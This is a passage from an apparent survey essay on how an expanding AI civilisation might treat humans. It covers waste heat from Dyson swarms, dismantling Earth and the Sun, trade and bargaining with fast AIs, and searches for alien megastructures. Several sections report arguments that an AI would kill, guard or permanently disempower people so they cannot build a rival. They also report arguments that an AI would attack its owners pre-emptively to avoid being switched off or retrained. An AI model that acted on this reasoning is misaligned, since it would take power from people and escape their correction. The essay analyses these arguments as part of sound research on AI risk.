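A gap would not be enough, because the collectors give off heat. If a swarm inside Earth's orbit radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would get about as much heat from the collectors as it got light through the gap. Its effective temperature would rise by at least the 48°C in the table. To prevent this, the swarm could send its heat out above and below the plane of Earth's orbit, or the AIs could put a ring-shaped reflecting screen near Earth that let sunlight through the middle. The screen would need far less material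 than the swarm, but someone would have to decide to build it, so a civilisation that took no interest in people and left a gap only by chance could still kill them with its waste heat.

### The planet and the Sun as raw material

How much an AI would give up by not dismantling Earth depends on what else it can use:

| What the AI can use | Earth's share |
|---|---|
| All the matter in the solar system | 0.0003% |
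| All the planets | 0.2% |
| The four rocky planets and the Moon | 50% |

Earth holds half the rock and metal in the inner solar system, which is worrying if an AI wants that material and can't yet mine the giant planets. But Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm needs only half of Mercury. Earth is also the hardest rocky planet to take apart. Lifting all of it into space would take about a week of the Sun's output, and nearly eight times as much energy per kilogram as lifting Mercury. Venus has four-fifths of Earth's mass and nobody lives there, so an AI with even a mild preference for sparing people could mine Venus first.

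Some people think an AI would go on to dismantle the Sun, which holds over 99.8% of the solar system's matter. The physical limit on how fast a computer can run rises with the energy it contains, and nearly all of that energy is in its mass. On this argument, a civilisation that wanted as much computing as possible would turn at least half of the Sun into machines and fuel, probably within 10,000 years. Rivals would do it to get ahead of each other. An AI with no rivals might do it too, because it could later rebuild the machines into something else but could not recover hydrogen the Sun had burned.

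The 10,000-year timetable is the weak part, because it would be very hard to take the Sun apart that quickly and keep people alive where they are. Pulling the Sun apart against its own gravity would take roughly as much energy as it gives off in 20 million years. Even if heat already inside the Sun supplied half of that, finishing in 10,000 years would take about 1,000 times the Sun's current power output. If 1% of that power leaked out as heat, evenly in all directions, Earth would receive ten times as much heat as it now gets from sunlight.

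A fast civilisation would also have little need to hurry. In 10,000 years the Sun turns less than a billionth of its mass into light. A civilisation short of matter could take a thousandth of the Sun, which would give it 333 times the mass of Earth and hardly change how the Sun looks from the ground. It could also start with stars that have no inhabitants.

If an AI civilisation used up the whole Sun, it could light Earth with lamps that needed less than a billionth of the Sun's present output. People might not be able to tell the difference, but many would still object, and an AI that went ahead anyway would not be leaving them alone, even if it kept them alive. One reply is that keeping the real Sun would mean giving up an enormous amount of computing so that some people could have something they couldn't distinguish from a copy. That is a fair argument to make to people who own the Sun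 jointly with everyone else, but it has less force when an AI makes it to people who can't refuse.

### People who could build a rival

An AI could get heat, light and matter elsewhere, but the danger that people might build another AI comes from the people themselves. An expanding civilisation could therefore want to disarm humans even if it wanted nothing they own.

An AI could stop people from becoming a threat without killing them. The most advanced computer chips come from a small number of very large factories, which are hard to hide. An AI could shut them down and inspect whatever people built afterwards. Shulman's proposal goes further and gives every person several superintelligent guards. At Henson's figure of 20 kilowatts for a mind running at a million times human speed, one guard per person would take 1.6×10¹⁴ watts, eight times humanity's present power use. That would warm Earth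 by less than 0.1°C and use less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. The guards could also think more slowly, since people move slowly. At a thousand times human speed, a guard would have 100 subjective seconds to react in the tenth of a second it takes someone to flinch, and all the guards together would use less than 1% of the power humanity uses today.

A sceptic who argued with Shulman about this thought killing everyone would still be simpler than guarding them, since an AI could surely do it in less than a day. Guards would have to succeed for as long as people lived, which might be far longer than the Sun will shine. In that time, some genius might work out how to build an AI without writing anything down, then find an unwatched place to run it. Shulman argued that a new AI with only Earth's resources would face one with the resources of a solar system or more. The sceptic accepted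 that the smaller AI probably couldn't win, but argued that an AI that cared nothing for people would kill them if it expected to lose even slightly more from the risk of a breakout than from killing them.

If a rival could take everything the first AI would ever have, a one in a million chance of a breakout would be an expected loss 1,000 times larger than Greenblatt's billionth, so the security risk would matter far more than the lost sunlight. Once the AI's probes had left for other galaxies, though, a rival on Earth could never catch them and could threaten only what was nearby. The security case for killing people is therefore strongest while all the civilisation's industry is still around one star, which is also when it would have the most use for Earth.

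#### Life under guard

A society under guard might not really be left alone. India keeps visitors away from North Sentinel Island, whose people refuse contact, and doesn't interfere with how they live. It can do this because the islanders are no danger to India. Humans who knew how to build AI could be dangerous, so their guards would have to watch what they did with computers and perhaps what they taught their children. People would probably also have to stay on Earth or take guards with them, since colonists out of sight could build anything they liked.

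*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats something like this as a likely future. People would survive and could live as well as a very small share of the universe's resources allowed, but they would never regain control. Daily life might change surprisingly little for most people. A baker, for example, doesn't need advanced chips. But a society that can neither choose its own technology nor leave has lost more than most conquered countries do. In the terms used at the start, the AI would be sparing people and could not ignore them.

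### Trading with someone a million times slower

People would be safer if the AIs had some use for them, but the gap in speed looks like a serious obstacle to that. For an AI that thinks a million times faster than a human, waiting one minute for a person to answer a question would take nearly two subjective years, and a year-long lawsuit would take a million subjective years.

An AI civilisation could reduce this problem by employing a few minds at human speed to deal with humans. Each would need only a millionth of the power that a fast mind uses. People would be too slow to co-write papers with fast minds, but the delay wouldn't stop them from selling things.

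Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, disputes the common argument that a slow human society would have nothing to sell to fast AIs, just as ants have nothing to sell to humans. She thinks ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, looking for leaks inside walls or keeping other insects off crops. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar. For $5 they might clean the floor of a small cafeteria, which would be cheaper than paying a person. Humans can't force ants to do most of this work, and they don't buy it because they can't explain to ants what they want or promise to pay for it.

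AIs could talk to people, so that obstacle would disappear. Grace admits that the comparison also counts against people, because ants can do many things that humans can't, while people may eventually have no such skills to offer AIs. Even then, people could get out of the way, just as ants could if they understood "leave the house and we won't kill you", which would be better for both sides.

That is a real gain from trade, but a grim one for the ants. They lose the house, and the homeowner needn't offer them more than it would cost to get rid of them. A commenter on the forum post *Will AI and humanity go to war* thought that working out how ants might negotiate with humans was only "a small part of the ants' survival problem".

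#### When human work would still be useful

Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein are more hopeful about trade in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They think comparative advantage could keep human work useful as long as AIs had something more valuable to do with their time or hardware. They give the example of an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If it were short of computer chips, it might pay people to look after its servers, because using chips to steer a repair robot would leave fewer for finding primes.

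The argument works only if the AI's scarcest resource is something people can live without, such as AI chips. Salib and Goldstein say that an AI short of energy, which people need to survive, would have a strong incentive to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

A fast civilisation would probably run short of chips first and energy later, because chip factories would multiply along with everything else and faster minds use more power. Human work would then be most useful in the early years, while chips were scarce. It might last longest in physical jobs, because an AI that thinks a million times faster than a human still can't move a robot arm a million times faster than a human arm. It is less certain whether an AI would pay for a person's food, housing and farmland instead of building another robot arm.

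### Living off investments

Hanson doesn't expect humans to earn wages in the age of em. He thinks they could live off what they own, like today's retirees, whom younger people "rarely kill or steal from". Humans' share of the world's wealth would fall, but their total wealth would rise fast.

Suppose the em economy doubled every four weeks and human investments doubled every five. After two years, the investments would be worth nearly two million times their original value, but people's share of all wealth would have shrunk to less than 3% of what it was at the start.

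Anyone who began with investments would have a very comfortable retirement. But billions of people own neither land nor shares, and in an economy that had grown almost 70 million times larger, a tenant could lose a home to a data centre without anyone breaking the law. Hanson advises people to diversify away from wages before the change comes, which is good advice for those who can follow it. Protecting everyone else would require taxes or a public fund as well as shared property law.

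Today's retirees are also safer than humans would be. They vote, they have children among the workers, and most workers expect to retire themselves. Some of this protection might carry over to a society of ems, because old ems would retire too, many to slow, cheap hardware. An em that stole from slow humans would weaken the rules that protected its own old age. Hanson recommends mixing em and human institutions, and this seems the best reason to do so. AIs that never grew old would need such rules less, although any that slowed down for a long voyage would want their property to be there when they returned.

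Hanson's caveat about instability still applies, since the em era might end within a year or two. Nobody knows whether old contracts would still hold in the next era, and Hanson thinks the fate of humans is harder to predict than that of ems because humans would matter so little to the em economy.

### Why the two sides might fight

Property law can help only if it lasts, and Salib and Goldstein argue that today's law pushes people and AIs towards war. An AI is its owner's property, and an owner who finds that its goals are slightly off has good reason to switch it off or retrain it. The AI can foresee this, and because police and governments would side with the owner, it would have to disempower all of them at once to be safe.

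They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the side on the left:

| | The other side attacks | The other side ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Ignore | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

A treaty not to fight wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it. A law against switching AIs off wouldn't be reliable either, since people would gain by repealing it later. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs sign ordinary contracts, own property and sue. Courts can enforce a contract to trade a vaccine for computer time. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring.

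Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. This is true only for patient agents. If each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that trades once a day could therefore discount the future by up to about 20% per calendar year, which is very impatient by human standards, and still prefer trading to attacking. But a mind running a million times faster than a human's would live through 2,700 subjective years between trades. If it discounted by subjective time, it would attack unless its discount rate was below about 0.00002% per subjective year. The payoffs are made up, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, so the exact threshold means little, but fast minds that discount by subjective time clearly have much less reason to keep trading.

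The proposal to give AIs contract rights faces two further difficulties. Even with contracts, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because neither side wants to be trading peacefully when the other strikes. Its proponents hope that granting the rights would itself signal that people meant to cooperate. The proposal would also deny AIs the right to copy or improve themselves freely, because an AI population that could multiply at will might no longer need the deal. A civilisation that spreads by self-replicating probes would break that rule, so the rule would have to be working long before the first launch.

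#### Bargaining with a growing power

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein starts from the puzzle of why wars happen. War destroys things, so there should always be a peaceful division that both sides prefer to war. He thinks AIs and people would find it unusually hard to reach one.

The two sides might disagree about who would win, because nobody has fought such a war, AI abilities are hard to measure, and AIs could make military decisions in nanoseconds. People may also be too sure that AIs will always obey them. Even if the two sides agreed on the odds, the odds could change. A state that expects its rival to become much stronger has a reason to attack now, which gives the rival a reason to strike first. Goldstein adds that some compromises make this worse, because an AI that accepts an off-switch gives up power it would need in the next negotiation, as do people who allow an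 AI to improve itself.

The growth rates in earlier sections make this problem look severe. If AI industry doubled monthly, it would be nearly 17 million times bigger by the end of a two-year treaty negotiation than at the start. It would be sensible to agree on a limit to growth first. Goldstein suggests capping AI capabilities, though people would have to secure the cap while they were still strong enough to insist on it.

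He also worries that a war would be hard to contain. Human enemies have often stopped at lines that both could recognise without discussing them, such as a coast or the use of nuclear weapons. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory to match those that people want to protect. He proposes giving them some territory. Space might work well, because the top of the atmosphere is an even clearer boundary than a coast. An agreement that left Earth to people and everything else to AIs would be simple, and each side could easily see whether the other was keeping it. It would also fit Goldstein's model better than most territorial agreements, because the AIs would give up so little.

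### What a bargain would be worth

Both arguments concern AIs less powerful than this civilisation. Goldstein limits his to AIs with roughly human power and says that models of this kind don't apply to people who step on anthills. Salib and Goldstein also exclude AIs that could reliably overpower humanity. Both arguments' reasons for peace might apply while the AIs were still building up their industry, but would weaken steadily afterwards.

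In the bargaining model, let p be the AI's chance of winning a war and d the share of all resources that the war would destroy. People can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) from fighting, so they should refuse anything less. The AI can expect p(1 − d), so the most it would leave them is 1 − p(1 − d). Both amounts fall as people weaken and p rises.

| AI's chance of winning | Resources a war would destroy | Least people should accept | Most the AI would offer |
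|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 8% | 28% |
| 99% | 5% | 0.95% | 5.95% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.11% |

A strong AI could therefore prefer a deal to a war and still leave people much worse off than they are now. In the last row, nearly everything people could get depends on the damage a war would do. Salib and Goldstein mention that people might increase that damage with a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy things the AI valued if it took over. Such a system would be hard to set up against an AI with industry on several planets, and a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe.

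Even 0.11% might be plenty, depending on what the two sides were dividing. If they were dividing the Sun's output, people would get over three million times the energy that Earth absorbs today. If the AI had not yet left Earth and they were dividing the planet's land, people would get about 160,000 square kilometres. At the population density of Bangladesh, about 210 million people could live there, without enough land left to grow their food.

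## What the search for large civilisations has found

Nobody has observed how an AI civilisation treats the people it started among. But the universe is nearly 14 billion years old, and if civilisations elsewhere have grown as large as physics seems to allow, astronomers might be able to see them.

Astronomers mainly look for heat. Whatever a civilisation does with starlight, it has to radiate nearly all the energy back into space as heat. If a swarm of radius R catches a star's whole output L and radiates it outwards, its temperature T follows from:

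L = 4πR²σT⁴

Here σ is a physical constant, 5.67×10⁻⁸ in standard units. A swarm around the Sun at Earth's distance would settle at about 394 kelvin, and one 1.7 times as far out would settle at 300 kelvin, close to room temperature. Objects at 300 kelvin glow most strongly at infrared wavelengths of about 10 micrometres, compared with 0.5 for the Sun. A star inside a swarm would therefore look unusually faint in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared.

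A civilisation could make its heat harder to spot by running colder, which would also make its computers more efficient. But a swarm at 30 kelvin would need 10,000 times the radiating area of one at 300 kelvin, so a civilisation in a hurry would probably run warm.

Fast expansion should make the signal much bigger. After spreading at close to the speed of light for 100 million years, a civilisation could fill a region nearly 200 million light years across, containing thousands of glowing galaxies.

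### Searches for galaxy-sized civilisations

Griffith, Wright and colleagues looked for Type III civilisations in about 100,000 galaxies for the 2015 instalment of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*. The only earlier search had covered 163. They used data from WISE, a NASA space telescope that mapped the whole sky in the infrared, and assumed that any infrared light beyond what old stars emit was waste heat. This overstates the waste heat, because dust warmed by stars also glows in the infrared.

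Even so, no galaxy could be turning more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat, and only 50 could be turning more than half. All 50 seem to be natural. The most extreme has a feeding black hole at its centre, and several others are colliding galaxies full of new stars.

A civilisation that got its energy from matter could give off more energy as heat than its stars give off as light. Griffith and colleagues found no galaxy in which a civilisation's energy supply could be more than 5.7 times the galaxy's starlight. They also checked 1,732 sources of radio emission from hydrogen gas, in case one was a galaxy with all its stars enclosed. None combined strong infrared light with little or no starlight, as such a galaxy would.

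In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) set tighter limits on waste heat from 19,617 galaxies, half of them within about 280 million light years. For waste heat at 300 kelvin, the typical galaxy could be giving off at most 1.8% of the Milky Way's starlight. They conclude that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies could be giving off 21% or more.

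The calculation uses a standard rule for searches that find nothing. If a share f of galaxies hosts such a civilisation, the chance of finding none among N galaxies is (1 − f)^N. That chance falls below 5% when f exceeds about 3/N, or 0.015% for 19,617 galaxies.

The 0.016% figure holds only if all the galaxies excluded from N are natural. The method excludes any galaxy that is too bright in the infrared to meet the limit, instead of counting it as a possible find, so it can never detect a civilisation.

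Curtis and colleagues avoid this problem in the 2026 instalment of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*. They modelled the stars, dust and black holes of 129 galaxies at 24 wavelengths, from ultraviolet to infrared. A swarm and a dust cloud can give off the same infrared light, but dust also reddens the starlight that passes through it. When they tested the method by adding artificial swarms to the data, they could detect one that used as little as 4–5% of the starlight in a galaxy that had stopped forming stars.

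The light from all 129 galaxies can be explained without a swarm. But the sample is small, so up to 2.6% of galaxies could still have swarms that use a quarter of the galaxy's starlight.

Curtis and colleagues also describe two studies by the astronomer Brian Lacki. In the first, he looked for galaxies hidden inside very cold shells and found none among roughly three million. In the second, he pointed out that a civilisation might enclose only dim stars, which are the most numerous and last the longest. Since bright stars produce most of a galaxy's light, a patient civilisation could enclose most of the stars in its galaxy and stay below many of these limits.

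*Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) finds that at most about one in a million moderately large galaxies has artificial radio emission of Type III power. This limit from radio searches doesn't apply to civilisations that don't broadcast.

### The seven candidate stars

*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) searched for partly built Dyson swarms around individual nearby stars. It compared the light of each star with 220,745 models of stars with swarms, each covering at least a tenth of the sky as seen from its star.

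| Step | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Within about 980 light years | about 5 million |
| Visible to WISE at 12 and 22 micrometres | about 320,000 |
| Light resembles that of a star with a partial swarm | 11,243 |
| Not inside a dusty nebula | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, a companion star or bad data | 5,137 |
| Strong enough infrared signal | 368 |
| No problem visible in the images | 7 |

All seven candidates, labelled A to G, are red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that they look like ordinary mature red dwarfs, so the infrared light probably doesn't come from the dusty discs that surround young stars.

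Most of the infrared light seems to come from galaxies far behind the stars. WISE blurs together anything within about 6 to 12 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2024) reports radio sources close to three of the stars. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025) presents sharper images that helped to identify the source near G. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the infrared light came from the stars' positions. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports observations of D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope.

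| Candidate | Result so far |
|---|---|
| A | Radio source nearby, probably a background galaxy |
| B | Strong evidence of a background galaxy |
| C | Strong evidence of a background galaxy |
| D | Background galaxy about 1 arcsecond away |
| E | Background galaxy about 1 arcsecond away |
| F | No obvious background source |
| G | Black hole in a background galaxy, more than 5 arcseconds away |

F has not been ruled out, but that alone does not make it a strong candidate, because D and E also showed no obvious background source until the Webb telescope observed them.

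Zackrisson and colleagues explain why the 2024 team expected so few chance alignments. About one star in 80,000 has a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. The 2024 team applied that rate only to the few hundred thousand stars that WISE detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two to four alignments. But some stars may be in that group only because a galaxy behind them supplied the infrared light. Applying the rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60 alignments. That figure is too high, because many of those galaxies would have shown up in visible light, but it shows that seven false alarms wouldn't be surprising.

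This search was also badly suited to finding a fast-growing AI civilisation. An economy that doubled every year would go from using a tenth of its star's light to using all of it in just over three years. The star would then disappear from the visible-light catalogue that supplied the 5 million stars, so Project Hephaistos could find only civilisations that had stopped or slowed partway. Griffith and colleagues mention an older search for complete swarms, in which Richard Carrigan studied 11,000 infrared sources and found only a few weak candidates, which looked like natural stars.

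### Rare or restrained

Astronomers have therefore found no convincing sign of a large civilisation, either among nearby stars or in other galaxies. There might be none because civilisations hardly ever arise, or because they arise often and hardly ever grow large. The searches can't tell these apart. Suppose n civilisations have arisen in the 100,000 galaxies of the 2015 survey, and each had a chance p of taking over nearly all its galaxy's starlight. Finding none means, with 95% confidence, that:

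n × p < 3

If every galaxy had produced one civilisation, p would have to be less than about one in 30,000. If only three had ever arisen, all three could have been intent on expanding and the survey might still have found nothing.

The case that civilisations are rare is stronger than it may seem. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that people expect a crowded galaxy because they multiply single best guesses for unknown quantities, such as how often life begins. In the paper's simple example, a star's chance of producing a civilisation is the product of nine unknown factors. If each factor is 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. But if each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, the average number of civilisations is still 100, yet there is a 21% chance that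 the galaxy is empty, because a few very low factors can make the product tiny.

Using more realistic ranges for the terms of the Drake equation, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe at between 39% and 85%. If we are alone, we can learn almost nothing from an empty sky about what AI civilisations want, because there are none to observe.

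These searches would miss civilisations of fast minds that stay close together. Project Hephaistos could detect a swarm only if it gave off about a tenth of a red dwarf's light, or roughly 10²⁴ watts, which is the heat output of about two trillion of Henson's undersea cities. The view that fast minds stay close together predicts an empty sky, but an empty sky supports it only weakly, since the same would be expected if civilisations were rare. If civilisations are common, nearly all of them would have to stay small for the view to hold, and a single group that left could start filling its galaxy.

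*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) suggests that other civilisations are fairly ordinary and never reach the level of technology needed to build on the scale of stars. That would explain why searches have found no large civilisations, but only if every civilisation stayed below that level, and no known law of physics would keep them there.

Civilisations might also be lying dormant to save their energy for a colder future, as the aestivation hypothesis proposes. They could own whole galaxies and leave the stars burning, since shining uses up so little of a star's mass. But Bennett, Hanson and Riedel's reply removes most of the reason to wait. If dormant civilisations did exist, they would probably guard their property, and an AI civilisation from Earth might find that the stars it wanted to settle already had owners.

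Vallstrom (2026) offers a more hopeful explanation in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*. In studies of people, well-being rises only with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds the same amount. If the same is true of advanced societies, there may be no point in taking a whole galaxy. Sharing also becomes easier as societies get richer, and Vallstrom expects evolution to favour cooperative AIs for the same reasons it favours cooperative animals.

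Even if the benefit of energy grows only logarithmically, a civilisation could still gain a lot from a galaxy. Going from humanity's present power use to the Sun's whole output adds 31 to the natural logarithm of the energy supply, and going from one star to 100 billion adds another 25. A civilisation that thought the first step worth taking would have nearly as much to gain from the second, though it would have to wait much longer. Cooperation doesn't clearly prevent expansion either, because there is nobody to cooperate with in an empty galaxy.

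Of the possible reasons why searches have found no large civilisations, only moral restraint would be encouraging for a slower-thinking society such as ours. AIs that left distant galaxies alone out of consideration for others might also treat their neighbours well.

### Expanders that are too far away to see

Civilisations that expand without limit may exist, but too far away for us to see. Hanson and colleagues' "grabby aliens" model (2021) assumes that intelligent life requires several unlikely steps in a row. If there are n steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all by time t rises as tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation as one that stays habitable for 5 billion. Some small stars will shine for trillions of years, so humanity seems to have arrived strangely early.

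Their explanation is that there is a deadline. Expanding civilisations will eventually fill the universe and leave no room for newcomers, so a civilisation like ours has to appear before then or not at all. The model has three parameters:

- The number of hard steps, which they estimate from the history of life on Earth.
- The rate at which expanders appear, which they set by assuming that humanity's date is typical of civilisations about to expand.
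- The speed of expansion, which must be high because we don't see any expanders.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that expanding civilisations already hold 40–50% of the universe and that our descendants would meet some in 200 million to 2 billion years. The estimate depends on how early humanity appeared compared with when most advanced life should appear. If planets around small red stars can't support complex life, our early appearance is much less surprising. The estimate also assumes that expanding civilisations change how their galaxies look.

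Fast expansion explains the empty sky because a civilisation's ships arrive soon after its first light. If the ships travel at a fraction v of the speed of light, they cover a fraction v of the distance that light covers in the same time. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the ships would already have reached us from a fraction v³ of the volume from which the civilisation's light could have reached us by now.

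The physicist S. Jay Olson turned this into a probability in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*. He used the self-indication assumption, a rule that favours theories on which more observers like us exist. The rule favours a universe with many civilisations, while the fact that nobody has overrun Earth favours one with few expanders. Combining the two, he found that the chance that at least one expander is visible somewhere in the sky is:

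1 − v³

In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2017) works out what a sighting would mean for a young civilisation about to expand. He assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it and that both sides travel at the same speed. The last column below applies his formula to a newcomer that sees a rival just setting out 3 billion light years away.

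| Speed (share of light speed) | Time from first light to arrival, from 1 billion light years away | Chance that an expander is visible | Share of its reachable volume left for the newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 billion years | 88% | 35% |
| 80% | 250 million years | 49% | 13% |
| 90% | 110 million years | 27% | 6% |
| 99% | 10 million years | 3% | 0.6% |

A completely empty sky would be surprising if expanders travelled at half the speed of light, but normal if they travelled at 99% of it. However, no survey has looked for warm, partly enclosed galaxies across the billions of light years these models cover. The galaxies astronomers have checked most carefully are poor places to look for fast expanders, because ships that left a galaxy 280 million light years away at 90% of the speed of light would reach us only 31 million years after the light from their departure. Those searches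 are better at finding civilisations that fill one galaxy and then stop.

Olson finds that, for this distance, faster ships help the newcomer only up to about 75% of the speed of light. Above that speed the newcomer gets less, because the rival has already been travelling for as long as its light took to arrive, and this head start outweighs the newcomer's extra range. Seeing no rival is therefore good news for a civilisation that wants other galaxies, and gives it less reason to rush.

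Olson also connects these models to AI. Even if most alien species wanted nothing beyond their own planets, one of them might build a badly designed superintelligence that expanded anyway. He suggests that such accidents could be among the largest observable events in the universe.

### Why our survival tells us little

We can't conclude that expanding civilisations are harmless just because no alien AI has taken the Earth yet. If they use up the planets they reach, people can evolve only in places they haven't reached, so everyone who is around to ask the question will have been left alone so far.

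Suppose 100 planets could each produce a species like ours, and expanders reach 50 of them first. If the expanders take everything, only the other 50 species evolve, and they all see an empty sky, as we do. If the expanders spare living planets but build openly around them, all 100 species evolve and 50 of them see alien industry, but the number that see an empty sky is still 50.

Whether our empty sky is evidence of ruthless expanders depends on how we should reason about our own existence. If we treat ourselves as a random pick from the species that exist, an empty sky is certain in the first case, where expanders are ruthless, and has a 50% chance in the second, where they spare inhabited planets but stay visible. An empty sky then favours ruthless expanders by two to one. The self-indication assumption cancels this out, because it favours the case with more species, and the second case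 has twice as many. If expanders spared planets and also hid their industry from them, every species would see an empty sky.

The search results therefore barely help us decide between the view that AI would take Earth and the view that it would spare humans at little loss to itself. Both predict expansion, as does Schmidhuber's view that AIs would leave for space and lose interest in us. All three are consistent with an empty sky if civilisations are rare, or if expanding ones are fast and far away, but are hard to reconcile with it if civilisations are common nearby.

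Even finding a Dyson swarm might not reveal how its builders treated a slower-thinking society. Measuring only the swarm's total heat would not show whether the builders had left a gap for starlight to reach an inhabited planet.
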